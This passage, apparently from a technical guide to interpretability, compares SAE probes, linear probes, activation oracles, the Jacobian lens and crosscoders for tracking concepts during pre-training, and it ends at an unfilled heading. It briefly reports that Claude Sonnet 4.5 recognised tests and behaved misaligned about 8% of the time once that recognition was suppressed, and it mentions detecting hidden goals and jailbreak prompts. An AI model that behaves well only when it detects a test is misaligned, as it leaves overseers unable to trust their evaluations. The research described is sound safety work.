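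A more promising idea was to combine the two methods by restricting a probe to a few meaningful features. A probe on raw activations takes thousands of numbers as input, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The restricted probe might do better when those examples are scarce or unlike the texts it is later used on.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers, including the linear probe, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. All of them used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

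With so many versions to try, some SAE probe would win by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose a method for each task as a developer would, picking the one that did best on validation data and then measuring it on fresh test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. When they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one of the answers rare, they picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but including them did not improve the average score.

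SAE probes also gave no advantage on average when some of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase. A developer relying on its label would have expected it to detect the idea in any language.

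Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which the SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probes learn how to weight all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had built a strong enough baseline.

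Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same on a task of more obvious practical importance, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. Their hardest test used other datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. A linear probe scored 0.999. Probes on a handful of SAE features nearly matched it on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on the new ones, though the team had predicted the opposite.

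Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the rest came from information lost in the SAEs' reconstructions. A probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations for familiar prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower for unfamiliar ones. So a reconstruction that seems adequate on familiar prompts can lack information a detector needs on unfamiliar ones.

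This result helped persuade the team to give SAE research lower priority in 2025. Smith and colleagues say their result would not have been enough by itself, but other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They came to doubt that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call SAEs useless. They also noted that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could detect it less accurately than a probe. The tests are therefore good evidence about which detector to use, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features are real.

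### Getting an answer in words

A developer can use a probe to answer one question, or an SAE to get a list of features that somebody has to interpret. An activation oracle is a second language model, fine-tuned to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them, which the developer can ask in ordinary English. Researchers call this general approach LatentQA.

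Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that oracles trained on more varied tasks gave better answers in unfamiliar settings. The standard training mixture has conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after the tokens the activations came from. In one demonstration, a model playing Taboo had to help the user guess "tree" without writing the word. Given the model's activations, the oracle named both the goal and the secret word.

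It is hard to know where an activation oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. A developer who already has the text gains nothing from this. In Taboo, for example, a text-only model might also guess "tree" from the clues. A fair test would give a text-only model the same passage and question and measure how much better the oracle does.

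The 2026 paper proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, text the model wrote itself, and a stronger injection of the activations into the oracle. It describes these as partial remedies and predicts larger gains from a better self-supervised task, which nobody has yet found. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, makes a related criticism of other natural-language decoders, called NLAs. Users can't trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation, and the decoder may report a thought that the activation doesn't contain.

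Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to get words out of activations without a second model. Their Jacobian lens, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. They calculate how a tiny change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final-layer activations at that token and every later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

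$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

One method reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$, rescaling it, and applying the model's output step, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and applies the output step directly. The two methods agree in the last few layers, but the logit lens often gives unreadable results in earlier layers because the model uses different directions there.

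In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the copied sentence. To test whether such readings affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part carried only 6–7% of the variance. They then told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and tried to swap its choice for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the first part, against 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. These are Anthropic's results on its own model, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

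In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can also miss a property that the model is using. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readings only if the model was asked when the events took place. Anthropic says that the part of the activations the lens reads plays little role in fluent writing, grammar or recalling simple facts. So the lens may be good for finding an unspoken suspicion or plan but poor for finding a stylistic habit learned from a dataset.

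### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Both teams that found SAEs disappointing as detectors used them successfully to find faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the data before running their main comparison, so the SAE had helped improve the data used for the linear probe, which won.

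Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, an SAE feature for ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labeled "grammatical". Three language models then judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels.

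An ordinary probe could have revealed these faults too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the human-or-machine probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they could train that probe only because the data already came in two labelled groups. A developer with unlabelled customer conversations can't train such a probe. An SAE can still list the features that are unusually common in those conversations, and it needn't belong to the model the developer plans to train, because the aim is to learn about the data. Smith and colleagues suggest using SAEs for a small model to check data for a larger one.

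*A Pragmatic Vision* makes a similar distinction. It credits SAEs with uncovering a hidden goal in a model and signs that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, but it recommends building a dataset once there is something specific to study. This suggests using an SAE to form a hypothesis, then collecting examples and training a probe to test it.

### How much understanding to aim for

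Researchers disagree about tools partly because they have different aims. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely, as a programmer might recover the source code of a compiled program. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls working out how models think and operate "a task of overriding importance". A reliable dictionary of a model's concepts would have been a large step towards complete reverse-engineering, which is partly why researchers put so much effort into SAEs.

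Nanda once hoped for something similar, but Rob Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with him, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision probably dead. In the interview, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective. In its "pragmatic" approach, his team starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists among the reasons for the change disappointing progress and the trouble most existing techniques have with large models and long chains of reasoning. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 making SAE reconstructions more accurate without knowing how accurate they needed to be to be useful.

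*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They didn't have to reverse-engineer the model to find that the tests were misleading.

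Some critics think this gives up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who demand a visible benefit will miss such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that work on improving a metric will displace work on understanding. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks too many already prefer it. The team suggests stopping every two weeks or so to check whether an exploration is leading anywhere.

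Other critics doubt that full understanding was ever possible. A network with hundreds of billions of weights may have no accurate description short enough for a person to follow, and Smith and colleagues are unsure whether models contain a set of "true concepts" at all. Another commenter, who left interpretability out of a 2021 agenda for safety research, calls the disappointment entirely foreseeable. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, replies to sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* with cases where interpretability improved models. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier. These cases show the value of partial understanding, so they seem to support the pragmatists at least as much as those who want to explain the whole network.

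A developer choosing data or checking a training run mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute. The choice of method depends on whether they can name the concept they are looking for and whether it shows in the text.

| Target | Task | Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Sort documents by a property visible in the text | Language model that reads the text | No training; one model call per document | Misses what the text does not show |
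| Known | Check every request to a running model | Linear probe | Labelled examples (144 per concept in *AxBench*); almost nothing per request | Learns an accidental pattern in the examples |
| Known | Find a direction for steering | Difference of means | Same examples; no training | Includes anything else that differs between the groups; often weaker than a prompt |
| Partly known | Ask about an unspoken goal or belief | Activation oracle | Fine-tuning a second model; one call per question | Invents an answer, or only reconstructs the text |
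| Unknown, but the model could name it | See what the model is disposed to say | Jacobian lens | About 1,000 prompts for each model | Misses longer phrases and automatic habits |
| Unknown | Survey a dataset or model for surprises | SAE | High to train; low if someone has released one | Misleading labels and missing concepts |

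## Labelling features and testing the labels

An SAE gives each feature a number and a direction but no name, so a label has to be worked out from the text on which the feature is active. Feature 6159 in a dictionary for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, is active on Chinese text. The dictionaries for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B hold more than two million features, too many for people to label, so language models write most of the labels. Each label is a guess, usually based on a few dozen snippets of text. Developers who plan to delete data or change a training run because of a label need to know how reliable it is.

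### How a language model writes a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a labelling procedure that later studies have reused. They ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired and listed how strongly it fired on each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then described what the snippets had in common. For example, one feature fired in "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. The researchers put the cost of labelling a million features at $200.

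One test of a label, called detection, gives it to a language model along with new snippets and asks which ones the feature fires on. In a variant called fuzzing, certain tokens in the snippets are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. A label that names the right words but misses the context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so comparing the two scores helps locate the mistake. Both tests include snippets where the feature does not fire. In an older test, simulation, a model predicts the feature's strength at every token. Simulation takes more computation and concentrates on snippets where the feature fires.

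### What the strongest examples leave out

A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens fires 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, so its 40 strongest examples are the top 0.4% of its activations. If all 40 are about cancelled ferries, the label "cancelled ferries" fits them, but the other 9,960 may include late trains and closed roads. A developer who used this feature to delete texts about cancelled ferries would delete those texts too.

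Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the examples that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific, but often failed to describe its weaker activations. Sampling at random from a wider range of activations produced labels that covered more of the feature's behaviour but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. When they took examples from every tenth of the range, some labels became too broad to be informative. The number of features that fire also depends on the text sampled. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired in the 10-million-token sample, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

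Any way of choosing examples can mislead, so a label needs testing on text where it might fail. Random snippets on which the feature is inactive make the test too easy, because almost any label about ferries will rule out a cake recipe. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend hard negatives, which resemble the concept but lack its essential part. For "cancelled ferries", these would be passages about ferries that left on time or about cancelled flights. They also recommend checking whether the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones in the same dictionary, since one description can fit several features.

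A test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can make a label look better than it is. Suppose a feature labelled "medical advice" fires on 99% of passages that give medical advice and on 1% of all others. On such a test, the label is right 99% of the time. But in a dataset of 100,000 passages, of which 100 give medical advice, the feature fires on 99 of those and on 999 others. A developer who deletes every passage it fires on will delete about ten passages that don't give medical advice for each one that does.

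Two newer methods are meant to produce better labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a language-model agent that proposes competing labels and writes prompts to tell them apart. The paper reports better labels than a single attempt produces. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-form English with a small structured language. The resulting labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

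### Features that miss their own concept

A random snippet on which a feature doesn't fire seldom contains the feature's concept, so detection and fuzzing rarely reveal when a feature fails to fire on its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these failures by generating new text. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They didn't show GPT-4.1-mini a label, because a vague label could produce irrelevant texts and make a good feature look insensitive.

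In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features scored well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The new texts seem to have been a fair test, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of texts that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the original snippets, compared with 83% of snippets that did activate them.

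Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the researchers had to leave out rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened snippets, which together made up 79% of their sample from this dictionary. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider. One known cause is absorption, where a narrower feature fires in place of a broad one. If a developer counts harmful requests with a feature that misses half of them, the dataset will look safer than it is.

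### Changing a feature while the model runs

Even a feature that fires in exactly the right places may have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, a developer can change the feature and see what happens. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of its direction:

$$x' = x - a_i d_i \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha d_i \quad \text{(steering)}$$

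A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. Ablation changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive, while steering with a fixed $\alpha$ changes every activation it is applied to.

An English answer that drifted into Chinese, described in *Qwen-Scope*, illustrates both the strengths and the limits of such tests. The Qwen team ranked features by how strongly they activated on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese, number 6159. Suppressing it kept the answer in English. In a second example, the team activated a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

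The result is some evidence that the direction affects which language the model writes in, but it doesn't explain why the model switched. A feature that responds to Chinese text will be active once the model has started writing Chinese, whatever the cause. Suppressing the feature would stop the Chinese whether the original cause was a name in the prompt or training examples that mixed the two languages.

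The result in a single case could also be due to chance. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a second attempt might have stayed in English even without the suppression. If the prompt led to Chinese in half of all attempts, one answer entirely in English would be weak evidence that the suppression worked, while ten out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The team reports no repeated attempts for this case and no control in which it suppressed an unrelated feature by the same amount. It also doesn't report whether the model could still answer a Chinese prompt with the feature suppressed.

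Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the kind of control that is missing here. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the words the feature promotes, a method that needs no example texts. Then they chose features whose top words clearly belonged together, set each one to zero where it fired strongly, and measured how much the score of its top word changed. At the same position, they also zeroed a comparison feature of matched size whose top words did not belong together. Across the layers of two models, the chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. But under their thresholds, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had coherent top words, so most features need another test.

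Some features are easier to label by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B write words to do with reputation, although its label scored only 0.6 on detection. To score labels for such features, they generated text with and without the change to the feature and measured how much more probable the label became:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{changed text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

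They compare scores only between changes of equal strength, because a strong enough change can make a model repeat a single word, and such output is very easy to describe.

A well-controlled edit can still give the wrong account of the unedited model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two parts, one that tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, and another that could influence the output but was normally inactive. When researchers copied the direction's value from one text to another, the first part's signal passed through the second and changed the answer by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. An ablation can also miss a route the model does use, because a second route may produce the same answer when the first is removed. A developer who only wants English answers can accept an edit that works by an unusual route, but to repair the training data behind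 the drift away from English, they would need to know what caused it.

### Good labels from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high labelling score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. If it does, SAEs trained on a random network should score badly. The researchers trained SAEs on trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

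Features in a random network can still get accurate labels because the network starts each token from its own list of numbers and scrambles that list in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "ferry", and "the word ferry" is an accurate label for it. When the researchers replaced each token's starting list with fresh noise every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. They are unsure whether random layers only preserve the sparse structure of language or also add some of their own.

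They did find a measure that separated trained from random networks, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in random models. High entropy doesn't guarantee that a feature is meaningful, though, because the version with fresh noise had high entropy throughout.

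Heap and colleagues claim only that average labelling scores can't show that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. For a developer, low entropy mainly suggests that the feature may be unnecessary, since an ordinary text search can find the word "ferry".

### Whether another run finds the same features

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features recurred. SAEs with the older L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK. The researchers concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

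The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its detector and direction both matched those of the same reference feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a variant of TopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. With the L1 penalty, the figures were 28% and 47%.

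Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a developer who cuts the training data to save storage may get similarly accurate reconstructions from a different set of features. In one loosely matched pair, the small-data SAE's feature was labelled as medical topics and the reference SAE's feature as mathematical expressions and code. Because these SAEs differed in their training data, the result doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone.

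The best reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and found that a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average is much higher than 30%, but the model was different and much smaller, the dictionaries were an eighth as wide, and only the features' directions had to match.

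The unstable features also mattered less. They fired less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The labels for unstable features tended to describe superficial patterns, and 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

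Unstable features don't seem to be pure noise, however. Taken together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differed. A small example shows how this can happen. One SAE might learn the three axes as its directions, and another might learn

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

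Both sets rebuild the activation $(1, 1, 1)$ exactly, with every feature at strength 1. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features.

A more basic problem is that SAEs may not find a canonical set of features, which would be unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between dictionaries of different sizes and showed that SAEs can be incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many features were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. For instance, a "ferry timetable" feature might combine "ferry" and "timetable".

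They accept that SAEs may still be useful and suggest choosing a dictionary width to suit the task. This seems right for many training decisions. To remove medical advice from a dataset, a developer needs a feature that reliably detects medical advice, and it doesn't matter whether a larger dictionary would split it in two. But when a developer counts features, for example to report that a dataset activates 80% of those for some subject, the result depends on the dictionary as well as the data.

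### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not be single directions in any dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week as points around a loop, and temperatures, years and colours as other curves and surfaces. When they moved activations from the average position for one day towards the average position for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

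They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer, and each type split these shapes across more features than necessary. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A labelling model shown only one of these features might describe it as "years ending in 7" or invent a historical theme, and would probably miss that the features belong together.

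Steering along a single feature can also go wrong when a concept's values lie on a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with a feature pointing at each, then adding the Thursday direction at strength 1 to a Monday activation gives a point in a direction midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, instead of reaching Thursday. That point is less than half as far from the centre as any of the days.

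Bhalla and colleagues, several of whom work at Goodfire, use this geometry to partly defend SAEs. Two runs can cover the same curve with different features and both be right, which would explain some of the instability. The geometry would also help explain poor labels and weak steering. They propose looking for groups of features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. Without labels, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

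### Before a label decides anything

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label. They count a few selected activating examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen text as moderate, and success against hard negatives, counterexamples and similar features as stronger. Claims about what a feature does inside the model also need controlled interventions.

1. Write down the label, the decision that depends on it, and a result that would show the label to be wrong.
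2. Collect examples from the whole range of strengths, using the dataset in question.
3. Test the label on unseen text with hard negatives. Then read a random sample of what the feature flags in the real dataset, where the concept may be rare.
4. Have a language model write new examples in every language and format that matters, and count how many the feature misses.
5. Try a text search and a linear probe on the same task, since probes usually detect known concepts better than SAE features do.
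6. If the plan is to suppress or strengthen the feature, run ablation and steering on many prompts, several times each. Change an unrelated feature by the same amount for comparison, and measure what else the model gets worse at.
7. Look for the feature in an SAE trained with another seed. If it isn't there, check whether it belongs to a group that is.
8. Repeat the tests on later checkpoints, because the meaning of a feature can drift as the model trains.

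## Tracking which concepts form during pre-training

Training a separate SAE on each saved checkpoint doesn't reliably show when a model began to represent a concept, such as plural nouns. SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in the next. Two SAEs can also learn different features even from the same activations, so if a later SAE has no plural-noun feature, the model hasn't necessarily lost the concept.

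One remedy is to match the features afterwards. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models, which belong to a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. They paired features from neighbouring checkpoints if the features' strengths on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method can't distinguish a failure to find a match from a real change in the model. A crosscoder needs no matching because it learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints.

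### One dictionary for several checkpoints

The developer runs the same text through every checkpoint and saves the activation $x^c$ at each token for each checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder turns these activations into a single list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each one with a separate set of directions:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\mathrm{enc}}^c x^c + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^c = b^c + \sum_i a_i d_i^c$$

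The strengths $a_i$ are the same for all checkpoints, but feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i^c$ in each. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a penalty for activity:

$$L = \sum_c \lVert x^c - \hat{x}^c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i a_i \lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

Unlike most SAEs, a crosscoder doesn't fix the lengths of its feature directions, so changes in length across checkpoints show when a feature appears, strengthens or fades. Suppose a plural-noun feature has strength 2 on some token, and its directions at three checkpoints have lengths 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The feature adds nothing to the first checkpoint's reconstruction, a vector of length 1 to the second and a vector of length 3 to the third. So the concept appeared between the first two checkpoints and then grew stronger.

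If the first checkpoint doesn't represent plural nouns, a direction with a length above zero there would add to both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so training pushes that length towards zero. The penalty multiplies strength by length because, if it counted strength alone, the crosscoder could halve every strength, double the length of every direction, and get the same reconstruction at half the penalty.

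To compare two checkpoints, researchers often divide the length for the later checkpoint by the sum of both lengths, $\lVert d_i^2 \rVert / (\lVert d_i^1 \rVert + \lVert d_i^2 \rVert)$. A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the later one, and 0.5 means both have it equally. The same measure can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version.

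### How three models learned agreement

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The octopi". They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. To pick checkpoints, they looked for jumps in accuracy on agreement tests and for changes in the similarity of middle-layer activations. Pythia's accuracy, for example, rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

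They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints, using 400 million tokens for each. The table shows how much the loss rose when they replaced each model's activations with reconstructions from the triplet crosscoders.

| Model | Tokens seen at each checkpoint | Added loss at each |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3T | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
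| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B, 341B | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

The paper describes the added loss as mostly below 0.2, which is accurate for the early checkpoints. But at Pythia's last checkpoint the added loss is 0.54, which means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 42% on geometric average. The crosscoder may therefore miss some concepts that form late. The low figures for early checkpoints are also less impressive than they look, because a model that predicts badly has less accuracy to lose.

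A feature can be present without affecting the task, so Bayazit and colleagues also measured each feature's effect on the answer. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. The indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}$ of a feature is how much $m$ rises when the feature is removed. RelIE, the relative indirect effect, is one checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^c \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{c'} \rvert}$$

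They estimated the effects from gradients because removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow. RelIE uses only the size of each effect, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would count as shared between them.

In Pythia, the features that mattered early were mostly detectors of particular tokens. One responded to "-ans" in words like "vans", and its share fell from 0.53 at 1 billion tokens to 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. At 4 billion tokens, the important features included a detector of plural nouns for people. By 286 billion, the model relied more on features for prepositions (with a share of 0.99) and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so a developer watching only the benchmark would have missed the later change. OLMo developed similarly over a longer period,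 with new grammatical features still appearing at 3 trillion tokens.

Early in pre-training, BLOOM had many features for single languages, such as one that detected main verbs only in English. Later it had more features that worked across languages, including one for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Languages in Latin script overlapped more. Most of what Hindi shared with other languages came from punctuation and brackets.

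The researchers labelled these features by hand, looking only at the ten most influential for each checkpoint and task, and early features were often hard to interpret. But *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) supports the general pattern using a different method. It compared the proportions of different kinds of feature at each checkpoint, which doesn't require matching individual features. Features for single tokens became more common from early to mid-training, and features for broader concepts became more common after that. Features specific to English or Japanese also came before features that linked the two languages.

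### When features appear and how long they last

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features in much finer steps, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To check that the length of a feature's direction indicates the concept's strength, the researchers trained probes on each checkpoint to predict when the feature would be active. The probes' error correlated with that length at −0.867 on average, so probes tended to be more accurate when the direction was longer.

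Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about two billion tokens. This timing fits the jump in agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues saw. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

Features that respond to the previous token came next, around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

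Most features that emerged were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000, and a feature that appears at that step and never fades is present in the other 21, or 66%.

Ge and colleagues also traced which features help with sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times, which is further evidence that a model can change how it does a task during training.

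### When the output lags behind

Using a model's answers to judge when a concept formed can give too late a date, because the model also has to learn the readout, the weights that turn the final activation into scores for tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B on simple subject-verb agreement. By training step 512, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the final activation whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

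To follow the readout itself, they trained a crosscoder on its weights at 32 checkpoints instead of on activations, so they didn't have to run any text through the model. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. RelIE measures effects on the output, so changes in the readout can affect its scores. At Pythia's 1-billion-token checkpoint, at about step 500, some features that seem unimportant by this measure may already carry the information. This problem doesn't affect the lengths of directions in a crosscoder trained on middle-layer activations.

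### Why larger models keep rare skills

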